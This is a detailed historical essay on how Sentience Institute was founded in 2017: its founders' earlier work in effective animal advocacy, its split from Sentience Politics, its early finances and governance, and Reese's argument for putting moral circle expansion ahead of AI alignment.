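# The founding of Sentience Institute in 2017

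## Effective animal advocacy and the founders' work before 2017

Sentience Institute is a small nonprofit think tank that studies how humanity comes to give moral consideration to more kinds of beings. Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese, now Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis, launched it in June 2017. Both had worked in animal advocacy for some years, Reese mostly as a researcher and Witwicki mostly as an activist and organizer.

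The institute grew out of effective altruism, a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Effective animal advocacy applies the same approach to animals, mostly those raised for food. Its supporters usually justify this focus by scale (how many individuals a problem affects), tractability (how readily money and effort can reduce it) and neglect (how few people are already working on it). In its *Strategic Plan (2015-2017)* (2015), Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), a US nonprofit that researches and recommends animal charities, compared the number of living humans, about 7 billion, with the 24 billion farmed land animals. It added that farmed animals receive only a small portion of the money Americans give to animal causes.

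The field also relies on the ideas of sentience and the moral circle. Sentience is the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and suffering, and effective animal advocates generally hold that any sentient being deserves moral concern, whatever its species. The moral circle is the boundary around the beings whose interests people consider morally important. The historian William Lecky described a widening circle in *History of European Morals* (1869), and the philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known account of the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer argued that people first valued their kin and their own group, then their nation, then all of humanity, and that animals come next. "Moral circle expansion" refers both to this process and to deliberate efforts to bring it about.

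### Animal Charity Evaluators

ACE began in 2012 as Effective Animal Activism, a volunteer project of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. It hired its first employee, executive director Jon Bockman, in April 2013, merged with a US nonprofit called Justice For Animals, and took its present name that December. It mainly advised donors. Each year the staff considered a long list of organizations, reviewed some in more depth and recommended a handful. By 2016 they were judging each charity on seven criteria: room for more funding, cost-effectiveness, the likely impact of its programs, its response to success and failure, its track record, its leadership and strategy, and its internal culture.

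Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) began October 2014 with $11,567, enough for about a month and a half of expenses, according to that month's minutes, *Board of Directors Meeting* (2014). A matching campaign at the end of the year then raised a full year's budget. ACE's *2015 Year in Review* (2016) reports a staff of eight, three of them in research posts, and spending of $141,106. ACE considered 203 charities, named three top charities and nine "standouts", and by its own count influenced $828,156 in donations to them, a little under six dollars for every dollar it spent. However, ACE's *2016 Year in Review* (2017) puts the 2015 donations $1 million above ACE's own spending, which implies a total of more than $1.1 million, and ACE does not explain the difference. Animal Equality, one of the three top charities, attributed roughly 30% of its 2015 budget to ACE's recognition.

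So a very small group was directing a lot of money, at least by the standards of farmed animal charities, with little research to guide its decisions. The strategic plan acknowledges that researchers had carried out very few field studies of common advocacy tactics. ACE had tried two, on leafleting and on humane education, but neither had a large enough sample. The staff doubted that the results had led any advocacy group to revise a program substantially.

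It was also unclear what to measure. ACE estimated a charity's effect partly by the number of animals people spared by changing their diets, but it said it believed that the most effective interventions change a society's values and norms. The October 2014 minutes describe diet change as "not an obvious metric", though possibly a proxy for a change in values. The staff also didn't know the long-term effects of welfare reforms. A ban on cages might make people take hens more seriously or make them more comfortable eating eggs. ACE later judged its own 2014 report on leafleting too positive, and its preference shifted from interventions aimed at individual diets to corporate outreach and undercover investigations. By the end of 2016, a donor had committed $1 million to a research fund, but ACE still described the movement's evidence on interventions as "very limited".

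One attempt to get around the shortage was to study other social movements. When it announced the project, ACE explained that direct research on advocacy can only detect results that have already happened. Such research works tolerably well for a leaflet or a corporate campaign, but it reveals little about how activists might restructure an economy that depends on animal farming, because nobody has yet seen such a change. Other movements had attempted changes on that scale, some successfully, so their histories might supply the missing cases.

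Research interns did the work, usually on part-time, three-month placements. They first studied animal activism, then children's rights, fat activism, environmentalism and British antislavery. ACE later called the results "of variable quality" and regretted not consulting more experts or making better use of the existing literature. It dropped the program when it set its priorities for 2018, but still maintained that the history of other movements might be among the best guides available. By then Sentience Institute had produced its own antislavery study.

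### Reese's path to research

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), Reese volunteered at ACE from 2013 to 2014, while he studied neuroscience at the University of Texas and assisted in Russell Poldrack's cognitive neuroscience laboratory. In the summer of 2014 he was a research analyst at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that served as a model for ACE. From 2014 to 2015 he was a research assistant in Joshua Greene's Harvard laboratory, which studies how people make moral judgments. He graduated in 2015.

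His CV dates his service on ACE's board from October 2014 to August 2015, but the board's minutes suggest a more gradual rise. They list him as "board aide" in December 2014, "board volunteer" in January 2015 and an aide again in April. They first list him as a board member in June. He was treasurer in July and interim chairperson on 23 August.

Most biographies of Reese say he chaired ACE's board, and Sentience Institute's *Disclosures* and its biography of him do so without qualification. His CV lists "Interim Board Chair in 2015", which the minutes support. Simon Knutsson was still chair on 26 July, so if Reese's board service ended in August, he was chair for about five weeks at most. The exaggeration is small, but readers who rely on the biographies will imagine someone much more senior than a recent graduate serving temporarily.

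He left the board to become a full-time researcher midway through the 2015 charity reviews. Much of the job was talking to the people who ran animal charities. According to the call summaries in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Interviews & Conversations*, between July and October 2016 he spoke with leaders of Mercy For Animals, The Humane League, Vegan Outreach, Veganuary and the farm animal campaign of the Humane Society of the United States, among others. He also spoke with the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products. He was probably as well placed as almost anyone to see what the movement's leaders believed about strategy and how little data they had to settle their disagreements.

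ACE was meanwhile publishing a series on "foundational questions", those relevant to many charities. The posts covered how to account for an organization's long-term impact and how legal change relates to social change. A related post discussed whether it matters which idea advocates spread: the cruelty of farming, a change of diet, opposition to discrimination by species, or concern for wild animals. It is unclear who wrote these posts, but Reese wanted more of this kind of work. When the staff wrote up what had surprised them in the 2016 reviews, he argued that ACE should shift time towards foundational research and away from evaluating particular charities and interventions. He also criticized the existing qualitative process, which he sometimes felt might never amount to much more than listing the evidence, mulling it over and then having to "pop out an answer."

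In his outside work in 2016, he also gave a talk at Oxford on whether individual consumption is an effective tool for social change, published an article in Salon on the moral demand for cultured meat, and, late in the year, began writing a book on the end of animal farming.

### The 2015 article on wild animals

Reese first reached a wide audience on 14 December 2015, when the news site Vox published his article "Wild animals endure illness, injury, and starvation. We should help". The French journal *Les Cahiers antispécistes* published a translation in 2018 as *Maladies, blessures, faim… les animaux sauvages souffrent. Nous devrions les aider*. The article starts with the public anger over Cecil, a lion that an American hunter had killed in July 2015. Reese agrees with the anger, then argues that hunger, disease, injury and predators hurt vastly more wild animals than hunters do, and that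 hardly anyone works on the problem.

Reese proposes promoting the idea of helping wild animals and researching ways to do it, beginning with small trials. The two methods Reese suggests are vaccination and contraception. Governments already vaccinate foxes against rabies, though to protect humans. Contraception has been tried on some wild horses and deer, and could also keep a vaccinated population from outgrowing its food supply.

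Most of the article answers objections. Reese responds to the objection that such suffering is natural by noting that smallpox was natural too. Some environmentalists hold that nature as a whole has a right to be left alone. Reese asks them to imagine a burning house where they can save either their beloved paintings or the people asleep at the other end. He argues that nobody would choose the paintings, and that an abstract "nature" likewise should not outrank beings that feel. He takes the danger of side effects more seriously and asks for great caution, but he notes that medicine also advanced by intervening in enormously complex systems.

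The article quickly drew criticism. Kristen Gunther, in Vice's *Nature Is Violent*, accused Reese of hubris and listed interventions that had gone wrong, including the pesticide DDT and the cane toads that Australians imported to control beetles. Even in Yellowstone, which ecologists have studied for decades, a decline in trout and whitebark pine unexpectedly led grizzlies to eat more elk calves. She also questioned whose suffering counts, since saving the antelope starves the leopard. Susan Matthews, writing in Audubon, called the article's view of nature "staggeringly narcissistic". She argued that "good" and "bad" are human judgments and that vaccines and contraceptives would make populations swing violently. The vegan site Ecorazzi complained instead that the article had overlooked the 56 billion animals that people kill for food.

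Some of this criticism misses Reese's argument. Both ecological critics dwell on predation, for which he proposed no remedy, as Gunther points out. Gunther also complains that he never explains why humans have a duty to act, but his burning house example is meant to explain this. Her remark about horses is more damaging. She reports that contraception in feral herds has proved expensive, impractical over large areas and of doubtful effect on numbers, and contraception was one of only two methods he had proposed. The burning house example shows that feeling beings matter more than objects, but it does not show that anyone knows how to help them.

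Philosophers later made this practical objection more carefully. *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018) criticized bolder proposals, such as editing the genes of prey or turning predators into herbivores, and concluded that any intervention needs models that reliably predict its effects on ecosystems and on the animals' welfare. This demand for research before action is close to what Reese had asked for.

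Reese and his critics disagree more deeply about whether to focus on individual animals. Gunther and Matthews think conservation has to focus on populations and habitats instead, while Reese ends by asking readers to remember the individuals. ACE took the same position as Reese in its strategic plan, ranking the wellbeing of sentient beings above biodiversity and species. In October 2014, some of its board members had thought that the organization's documents gave wild animals too much space and might put off newcomers, while others thought the subject was important enough to warrant the space. The reception of the Vox article gives some support to the concern about putting off newcomers.

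The article also made an argument that mattered later. Reese had no tested intervention to offer, but he wanted people to start caring immediately because he thought technology would one day make safe help possible, and someone would have to want to use it.

### Witwicki's path through activism

Witwicki's background was more practical. According to Sentience Institute's biography of her, she worked as a front-end engineer, building the parts of a website that visitors see, and co-organized an unnamed grassroots animal advocacy organization. She also took part in many animal rescues and volunteered as a graphic designer for several advocacy groups. The institute's disclosures list two more earlier affiliations: Animal Place, a sanctuary for farmed animals in California, and Direct Action Everywhere, a grassroots network. None of this is dated, so her career is much harder to reconstruct than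 Reese's.

Witwicki had worked with Direct Action Everywhere, a network that stages confrontational protests and "open rescues", in which activists remove animals from farms without hiding their faces. Whether such tactics work was one of the movement's most contested questions, and researchers could not yet answer it. ACE's board discussed the question at the same October 2014 meeting. Singer, then a board member, said that in his experience change comes from appealing to people's better side. The minutes also record a suggestion to look at the existing evidence and have the community gather more.

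By August 2016, Witwicki had commented on Reese's *Why animals matter for effective altruism* (2016), an introduction for newcomers to the movement, and was one of fifteen people he thanked for their comments. Both founders then worked at Sentience Politics, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation that combined animal politics, research and movement-building. Witwicki was its director of communications. Reese, who had left ACE after about a year and a half as a researcher, was a senior fellow. His CV doesn't list this job separately. It dates his work at Sentience Institute from 2016, a year before the launch, apparently because he includes his time at Sentience Politics, the parent project, which split in 2017.

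## The split from Sentience Politics and the setting up of the institute

Sentience Politics, where both founders worked, had been a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) since 2014. Some of Sentience Politics' research had little to do with politics. In late 2016, for example, its staff were planning a catalog of the scientific evidence that various animals are sentient, such as their responses to painkillers. Animal Charity Evaluators had started a similar project but paused it, handed over the material it had collected, and expected Sentience Politics to finish the catalog within a year or so.

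Within that year the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) split up the project. According to its *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*, a "comprehensive strategic review" had convinced it that the political work and the research were both worth continuing, but in separate organizations. EAF didn't explain its reasoning further. One plausible reason is that the political side had just found its main task. Sentience Politics had recently launched a national popular initiative to ban factory farming in Switzerland, where citizens can force a vote by collecting enough signatures. EAF had wanted such an initiative since 2014. The campaign needed Swiss staff and voters, whereas advocates anywhere could use the research.

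The reorganization was under way by mid-April. EA Funds' *April 2017* (2017) lists a $30,000 grant to EAF from the Animal Welfare Fund, a pool of donations distributed by a manager at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The money was for Ozy Brennan and Persis Eskander, who studied wild animal welfare and had lost their funding through "internal changes at EAF".

The political campaigners kept the name Sentience Politics and formed an independent association under Swiss law, with Meret Schneider and Sophie Kwass as co-directors. EAF continued to help with its operations. Witwicki and Reese took the research on advocacy to the new Sentience Institute. Brennan and Eskander's project stayed with EAF, under the name Wild-Animal Suffering Research. EAF didn't assign the sentience catalog to anyone in its announcement, although ACE had stopped its own work to make way for it. The institute soon chose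 a narrower research agenda.

The split was also slightly less complete than the announcement suggests. Sentience Politics' *Transparency* page still lists scientific research among the association's purposes, and Jonas Vollmer, who stayed on the Sentience Politics board, soon chaired the institute's board too. In practice, though, the two organizations operated separately. The Swiss campaign was still raising money four years later, when EA Funds' *July 2021* (2021) recorded a $125,000 grant for it.

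### Dates and legal form

Witwicki and Reese announced the institute on 2 June 2017, and Witwicki gave a talk about it in Boston that weekend. The 2016 date in Reese's CV, which is also in a later version from September 2025, matches when some of the work began. Witwicki started her study of British antislavery in late 2016, when Reese also submitted the proposal for his book, and both became institute projects. Sentience Institute's *2019 End of Year Summary* (2019) dates the organization itself to June 2017. 501c3 Lookup's *Sentience Institute Inc*, a republished tax record, wrongly gives February 2019 as the founding date, which is when the US tax authority, the IRS, ruled that the institute was a charity.

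Witwicki became executive director and Reese research director. They were the only staff at the launch, and the institute had no charity status of its own. US donors can generally claim a tax deduction only for gifts to organizations with that status. New nonprofits therefore often use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts donations for them and passes the money on. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was the institute's fiscal sponsor and took donations through a special fund on its donation platform.

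Sentience Institute presented the arrangement as temporary while it applied for charity status, but the application took more than a year to submit. Sentience Institute's *Board Meeting Minutes* record that in July 2018 Witwicki told the board that she had finally submitted it, and that the lawyers, who were working for free, had repeatedly delayed it. The ruling came about twenty months after the institute's launch.

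The institute became a New York corporation, and its board adopted bylaws on 22 August 2017. Its stated purposes were to publish research on how to expand the moral circle and to advocate for whichever strategies the evidence favored (Sentience Institute, 2017). Most of the other provisions were standard. Directors with a financial interest in a decision had to leave the room before the vote, nobody could vote on their own pay, and no employee could chair the board. If the institute closed and the board couldn't choose a charity to inherit its assets, the assets would go to ACE, Reese's former employer.

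The bylaws gave the executive director unusual protection. She sat on the board automatically, and the board could dismiss her only by a vote of three-quarters of its entire membership, which on a board of three meant all three votes, including her own. The other two directors could have got around this by electing a fourth, but the rule was still a weak check on a founder. It may well have been an accident, since the bylaws are carelessly drafted elsewhere and give the maximum size of the board as "nine (11)".

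The published documents do not show who the first directors were. The bylaws provide for three and leave their names to the certificate of incorporation. In January 2018 the board decided to publish its minutes from then on but to withhold those for 2017, because it had not made "that many major decisions". This is a strange description, since in those months the board had adopted the bylaws and the institute had made its first hire. The earliest board on record, which met on 22 January 2018, consisted of Witwicki, Vollmer and the psychologist Diana Fleischman. The same three may have served from the start.

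### Money and staff

EAF gave the institute a seed grant of $60,000, enough to cover its initial costs and all its expenses through December 2017. The founders wanted another $23,000 before they began interviewing for a third person. With more money, they hoped to run polls costing roughly $1,000 to $5,000 each, and with over $100,000, they thought they could hire a fourth person. They presumably reached the first target, because J. Mohorčich, a researcher with a background in political science, joined in early October.

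By December the seed grant had nearly run out. In *What We Can Do in 2018 with Your Support* (2017), Witwicki estimated that the next year would cost about $227,000 with four staff. The institute had $42,000 and asked donors for the other $185,000 by the end of the month. If it raised only $119,000, it could keep three staff on minimal expenses, for a total budget of about $161,000. The remaining $66,000 was for the fourth researcher and the extra surveys. Neither plan included a reserve. Witwicki expected to keep raising money during the year, which was a risky assumption for a six-month-old organization.

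The Animal Welfare Fund was also cautious. EA Funds' *November 2017* (2017) describes its first award to the institute, $10,000, as "a small experimental grant". The fund's manager thought the farmed animal movement needed more high-quality research but didn't yet know whether the institute would supply it. The founders had impressed the manager, and so had the institute's survey of American attitudes to animal farming. The write-up calls the survey the institute's first work product, though the institute had already published a summary of the evidence on advocacy in June. The money arrived in January 2018.

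A second grant, of $70,000, followed in May. EA Funds' *March 2018* (2018) reports that the manager was still unsure the institute would expand the moral circle, but valued its data and case studies and thought it was helping to build the animal side of effective altruism. The grant was enough to support one researcher for a year, though the institute could spend it as it liked. According to EA Forum's *Sentience Institute* (2022), EA Funds had given the institute $80,000 by July 2022, the sum of these two grants. Wild-Animal Suffering Research, the project that had lost its funding in the reorganization, received $180,000 from the same fund over the three rounds of 2017 and early 2018.

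The December appeal probably fell short of $185,000. At the January meeting Witwicki reported that there was less money than expected, because of "a couple of errors", and that it would last at least ten months. She had hoped to bring in a fourth employee that February, but Jamie Harris, another researcher, started around the beginning of August. By then the institute had about $170,000, including money CEA was holding, and Witwicki felt comfortable budgeting a little over $250,000 a year. The board later judged that it should probably have waited even longer to bring Harris in, since Reese was too busy to give him much time at the start.

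Siviq's *Sentience Institute Inc*, which republishes tax filings, gives revenue of $184,785 for 2018, spending of $188,418, and year-end assets of $35,930. The institute spent about $39,000 less than it had budgeted, which must be partly because it paid a fourth salary for only five months. According to the minutes, it raised $134,000 in the last quarter alone, and the two grants bring that to $214,000, more than the filing shows for the whole year. CEA was still processing some of the donations, so the filing probably left them out. The year-end assets would have lasted only about ten weeks, but if the filing did leave out donations, the institute was in better shape than that suggests.

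Pay at the institute was low. In July 2018 Witwicki told the board that it could now afford salaries in line with entry-level pay at other organizations. Vollmer warned that other effective altruist groups regretted not raising salaries sooner. Witwicki wanted the founders to earn no more than senior researchers, and was wary of paying people what they asked for, because men tend to ask for more.

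### Working without academic credentials

Neither founder had a doctorate or an academic post. In the discussion under the launch announcement, Reese wrote that this was "at the top of our list of concerns" about communicating the research, and that there was no good fix. He said the first hire would ideally have a PhD, but he doubted that anyone with one would accept the salary. He had considered going back to school himself, but everyone he consulted thought it would take too much time. The founders hoped it would help that their network of outside advisers and reviewers included some academics.

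Reese also did not want to work inside a university, because he thought that academics face strong incentives other than accuracy, above all the pressure to publish, and that too few of them preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. He guessed that randomized trials by nonprofits in effective altruism, such as one by Mercy For Animals on online advertisements, were better than most academic trials. The most common fault of the nonprofit trials was a small sample, which he attributed mainly to a lack of money.

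This comparison is too generous to the nonprofits. ACE's two trials had too few participants to distinguish a modest effect from chance. More money might solve the problem, but the institute didn't have it either. Reese called his guess speculative, and it should probably carry little weight.

Reese had a better case when one commenter suggested paying graduate students to research some of the questions. He was open to funding individual projects, but said that junior academics have to satisfy the top journals and find topics that interest their professors, which would limit what they could do for animal advocates. Part-time researchers also take a lot of managing, and the institute had only two staff. ACE's experience with interns supports his point about managing. Still, he admitted that graduate students might bring expertise the institute lacked. He had been looking for people who knew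 the academic literature on social movements and also thought like effective altruists, and had found very few.

Reese eventually went back to school at the University of Chicago, where he earned a master's degree in sociology in 2021 and stayed on for a doctorate.

### Research standards and transparency

At the launch, the founders promised to preregister their randomized trials and to seek peer review for all their research. Most reviewers would be other researchers in effective animal advocacy, joined where possible by outside experts, such as a historian for a study of a social movement. The founders also promised to publish the institute's finances, internal policies and regular updates, along with a page listing its mistakes, as GiveWell and ACE did.

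Peer review mattered most because it was the obvious way to make up for the missing credentials, but the institute did too little of it. In December 2017, after the institute had published two case studies, Witwicki still listed a formal review process among the plans for the next year. The board discussed a board of advisers in January 2018, partly to improve the institute's credibility, and in July Witwicki reported that a handful of people had answered her invitations. According to the minutes from February 2019, Mohorčich's study of biofuels would get external review, but "previous reports did not due to time constraints". It isn't clear whether this refers to all the institute's earlier reports or only to Mohorčich's own, on nuclear power and genetically modified food. Even on the narrower reading, the institute broke its promise for two of its main publications.

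The institute published no randomized trials in 2017 or 2018, so the promise to preregister trials did not yet apply. Reese planned a randomized trial on advocacy messages, but by August 2019 it was "on the back burner".

The institute did better on openness. Its *Transparency* page has sections for the bylaws, the annual tax filings and a policy on harassment and discrimination. The early minutes are also candid. In February 2019 the board reviewed the past year's mistakes for a public page, and the minutes mention that Witwicki had taken about a year to thank one donor. Much of this came late, though. The institute later explained that it had taken a "product-first approach", putting research and outreach ahead of work such as internal documentation, which it gave higher priority in 2019.

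The institute also became less open in some ways. In August 2026 its transparency page had no section for mistakes, and the board minutes for 2022 and 2023 are mostly agenda headings with nothing under them.

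## Why the mission was moral circle expansion

Sentience Politics' old research agenda had covered most questions relevant to reducing suffering, including what sentience is. When Sentience Institute launched, a reader asked why it had dropped those questions in favor of research on advocacy. Reese answered for the founders in the discussion under the institute's announcement. Neither founder had worked at Sentience Politics when it wrote the agenda, and he thought the agenda reflected EAF's habit of keeping its options open.

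Several leaders in animal advocacy and effective altruism had advised the founders to choose a narrow focus. This would let researchers reuse their expertise across projects, whereas the old agenda had needed many different skills. The founders also wanted questions they could make progress on quickly, so they could tell whether the work was going well. They planned to forecast events such as corporate welfare reforms and to count the influential advocates who changed their minds because of the research. From these measures, they could learn fairly soon whether advocates found the research useful, but not whether anyone's moral circle had grown.

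The third reason concerned values spreading, or efforts to change people's values to improve the future. Effective altruists had discussed it for years. Reese thought that moral circle expansion, one kind of values spreading, fell between animal advocacy and work on the far future, which left it "kind of homeless". He compared it to cultured meat, which its supporters say scientists neglected because it fell between food science and medicine. Of the three reasons, only this one was specific to moral circle expansion, since a narrow focus and quick feedback would have suited many other subjects.

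The vision statement went well beyond farmed animals, describing a society that considers the interests of all sentient beings, whatever their species or "substrate", meaning the material a mind runs on, such as brain cells or computer chips. The founders had considered making digital sentience the institute's focus, but doubted that a new nonprofit could get much attention or money for it. Farmed animals were a much easier place to start. Companies were giving up cages for hens, the plant-based Impossible Burger had arrived, and Open Philanthropy had put tens of millions of dollars into the field. Animal charities also wanted research on strategy. Reese said the focus on farming could change within a few years, but he expected the institute to work on moral circle expansion "for the long haul".

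### An earlier case for spreading values

In an April 2013 essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik made a mathematical argument for values spreading. He compared it with preventing human extinction, which many effective altruists considered the best way to help the far future.

His example is a group that wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Suppose that N people are competing to shape the future, that U of them belong to this group, and that P is the probability that humans survive and colonize space. If the group's share of the future's resources is proportional to its size, the future is worth about P × U/N to its members. Raising either P or U by a given percentage increases this value by the same percentage. The group should therefore work on whichever of the two it can raise by a larger percentage.

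Tomasik guessed that an organization with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1%, while the same money might win over 1%, 5% or 10% more supporters for an unusual value. He also considered a case where the group places some value on an ordinary future, say one ten-thousandth as much as on the ideal one. With 5,000 supporters among 500 million people, preventing extinction then becomes 11 times more attractive than the simple formula implies. He thought spreading values would still be far better, because a group of 5,000 is so easy to enlarge by a large percentage.

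All these figures are guesses. As Tomasik points out, U/N is really the group's share in the far future, so new supporters count only if their values last. The formula also favors unpopular values. If a group already has 50 million supporters, another 50,000 is an increase of just 0.1%, no better than his figure for extinction. Many people already care somewhat about animals, while very few care about digital minds, so his argument supports starting with digital minds more than with farmed animals. A month after the institute's launch, Tobias Baumann similarly suggested in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017) that advocates might prefer neglected values, such as concern for digital sentience, to more common ones like concern for animals.

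### Reese's comparison with AI alignment

Reese published his full argument, *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, in February 2018. Because this was eight months after the launch, the essay is imperfect evidence of what the founders thought in 2017, although Reese mentions that he chose the cause before the institute existed. Before he wrote it, Gregory Lewis, who was interested in the topic, promised the institute $1,000 if Reese published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lewis did not necessarily agree with any of it.

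The essay compares moral circle expansion with AI alignment, work to make advanced AI behave as its designers intend. Among effective altruists, alignment was probably the most popular way to reduce extinction risk. They generally argued that preventing extinction was extremely important because humanity could spread through space and create an enormous amount of value. Reese agreed that the far future was enormously important, but thought its expected value, the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes, was close to zero.

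Reese expected powerful beings to keep using weaker ones, as they always have, for labor, entertainment, experiments or threats against rivals. The weaker beings might be digital. A sophisticated program that mines asteroids could be sentient but have no face or voice to arouse sympathy. He thought there was a "significant" chance that the moral circle would never reach all sentient beings. In a footnote, he put that chance at roughly 5–30% but said he wasn't prepared to justify the figure. He agreed that the circle had expanded and would probably continue to expand. His pessimism came mainly from how terrible the less likely outcomes could be, and from his view that the worst suffering a given amount of energy could produce would outweigh the greatest happiness it could produce.

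Some effective altruists reply that humanity should survive anyway, since future people can decide for themselves whether to expand or shrink civilization. Reese answered that this assumes they will decide well. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* also finds little value in keeping this option open, but it raises a different problem for Reese, which is that if humans died out, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might colonize space instead, possibly with worse results.

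Reese also compared the largest difference each cause could make. If the best possible future is worth +1, the worst −1, and an empty universe 0, changing humanity's values could at most turn the worst future into the best, a gain of 2. Preventing extinction could at most replace an empty universe with the best future, a gain of 1. Reese called this twofold difference a fairly weak consideration, because causes often differ by factors of ten or a thousand. An alignment project with three times the chance of success would more than make up for it. The difference also disappears if an unaligned AI would create vast numbers of suffering workers, because alignment could then produce a gain of 2 as well.

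His pessimism about the average future matters much more. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 0.005 if the future is worth +0.5 on average, but only 0.0005 if it is worth +0.05. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the worst future to the best is worth 0.02 in either case. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows what either change would cost, but they show why a reader who expects a good future can reasonably reject his conclusion.

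Reese's other main argument was that moral circle expansion was neglected. He knew of only one organization in effective altruism explicitly committed to it, his own, while several were working on alignment. This comparison depends on a narrow definition of moral circle expansion. ACE and its top charities together had a budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, compared with an estimated $6.6 million for all alignment work, so the two fields were about the same size if farmed animal advocacy counts. Reese preferred the narrow definition, but he also had a better argument than the number of organizations. He expected the gap to persist because humans have a selfish interest in alignment and much less of one in helping other beings.

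He thought the work was urgent because of "value lock-in", the possibility that some development will make a society's values very hard to change. The designers of a powerful AI might fix its values permanently, or space colonists might travel too far and too fast for anyone on Earth to influence them. If so, people can't safely wait until they have solved alignment to work on values.

Reese had originally favored alignment, along with building the effective altruism movement. He changed his mind after considering his own biases, particularly prejudice against other species and a wish to agree with his friends in effective altruism. The essay lists 16 traits that might bias someone towards alignment, such as eating meat or loving science fiction, and 17 that might bias someone towards moral circle expansion, such as being vegan or having activist friends. Reese thought the alignment list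 fitted him better. This makes his change of mind more interesting, but by 2018 he also ran an organization that depended on donors who agreed with him, a possible source of bias that neither list includes.

### Objections and replies

Reese considered the tractability of technical research the strongest argument against his position. He guessed that technical research tends to be easier than social change, and that AI alignment was a little more tractable overall. He also conceded that alignment had the better track record. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published an acclaimed paper on estimating the likelihood of mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Reese attributed most of the difference in track records to alignment's greater resources.

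Alignment may also offer more leverage because it focuses on the development of an AI with general abilities, a single event that could determine much of the future, whereas moral advocacy is spread over the whole of society. Reese found this argument "fairly compelling" and concluded that advocates should pay more attention to digital sentience and to the people who make decisions about AI.

Lewis also argued that designers who don't care about animals might still build an AI that learns better values than their own, while designers with a very wide moral circle might fail because of an arms race or a technical mistake. If the designers' values were what mattered, he thought opening a petting zoo at DeepMind, Google's AI company, made more sense than trying to abolish factory farming. Reese replied that such direct outreach would seem aggressive and cause a backlash, and that it would be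 hard to move AI researchers' views far ahead of those of the people around them.

He preferred to focus on farmed animals because their situation was the closest existing parallel to the future he feared, in which society ignores vast numbers of sentient beings. He had become less interested in wild animals, the subject of his Vox article, because he expected people, rather than nature, to cause most of the suffering in the far future.

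A more basic objection is that spreading one's values is uncooperative. In *Against moral advocacy*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Baumann explains the argument this way: when one group promotes its values, others promote opposing ones and the efforts cancel out, so they would all do better to spend the money on something they all want. Tomasik initially resisted this argument but later added a note to his essay saying he had underestimated the value of compromise. He still approved of using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about.

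Baumann replied that values are almost never exact opposites, and that expanding the moral circle doesn't harm anyone in expectation. Reese similarly replied that he had never met anyone who wanted to keep their moral circle small, and that he thought most people held their views on this casually, unlike their religion or their concern for their families. Both replies are probably too optimistic. People can like the idea of a wider circle and still object when they have to give something up for it, as they would under a ban on factory farming. Reese also admitted that he would expect more opposition to including insects, and more still to including simple computer programs, so his reply is weakest for the unfamiliar minds he was most worried about.

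Christiano was also more optimistic than Reese that people would reach good values by thinking carefully about them. Reese noted that Christiano had not specifically discussed concern for all sentient beings, which careful thought might be less likely to produce than values that help people cooperate. Forethought's later essay *Convergence and Compromise* supports some of Reese's skepticism. It argues that moral progress so far is not a good reason to expect people to converge on wanting what is actually best, and that they probably won't converge even under reasonably good conditions.

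The term "moral circle" is ambiguous. Reese, by then using the surname Anthis, addressed this in *Moral circle expansion* (2021), a journal article written with the philosopher Eze Paez. They describe moral concern as a gradient with many dimensions that is seldom a tidy circle, and they distinguish the circle people report from the circle their choices imply. The reported circle seems to be growing in some societies, but they argue that the circle implied by choices has clearly shrunk if one counts the more than 100 billion animals on factory farms. An advocate could therefore describe the same period as progress or as decline.

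Anthis and Paez's formal definition is also very permissive. A community's circle expands whenever it gives more consideration to some entities that previously had less than full consideration, so a society that admitted 200 beings and expelled 1,000 would still have expanded its circle. They acknowledge that this measures only gross expansion, and suggest subtracting the beings a society excludes to get a net figure, which advocates need if they want to know whether things are improving.

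### Whether concern for farmed animals carries over

Reese did not expect factory farming to last into the far future, because it is an inefficient way to make food. If he was right, ending it sooner would help an enormous number of animals but would not by itself improve the far future much. His long-term case for the institute's early work therefore depended on concern for farmed animals spreading to other beings. Anthis and Paez suggest that farmed animals "may be the gateway" to concern for future minds very unlike humans.

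Their historical evidence is mostly about reformers who supported several causes. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued for the abolition of slavery, equality for women and moral consideration for animals. William Wilberforce campaigned against slavery and helped found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. These examples show that the causes are compatible, but not how often people who take up one cause go on to another. Growing wealth might also have made people more generous towards many groups at once. Anthis and Paez consider this explanation and point out that the British slave trade was still very profitable shortly before Parliament abolished it in 1807. This is good evidence that moral arguments helped end the trade, but it doesn't show that abolition made anyone care more about animals.

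The psychological evidence has a similar weakness, because it is correlational. People who favor social hierarchies tend to be more prejudiced against both other races and other species, and a belief in a sharp divide between humans and animals predicts racial prejudice in children and adults. But a generally compassionate person might care about immigrants, pigs and robots without concern for one group having caused concern for another. Anthis and Paez write in their abstract that increased concern for some groups "facilitates concern for others", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. They also write that the expansion of concern among humans is "now spilling over" to animals. Their example is that scientists have become much more willing to accept that animals are sentient, but new research on animals could explain that equally well. They summarize the psychological findings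 more cautiously, writing that concern for different groups "may be interlinked", and call for more research.

They also give examples that count against the idea that the moral circle expands smoothly. Many Westerners are horrified by eating dogs but hardly think about the welfare of fish. Some societies now care less about dead ancestors than they used to, and some Roman philosophers thought animals had natural rights, which modern philosophers denied. Concern for one kind of being can evidently grow while concern for another stays the same or declines.

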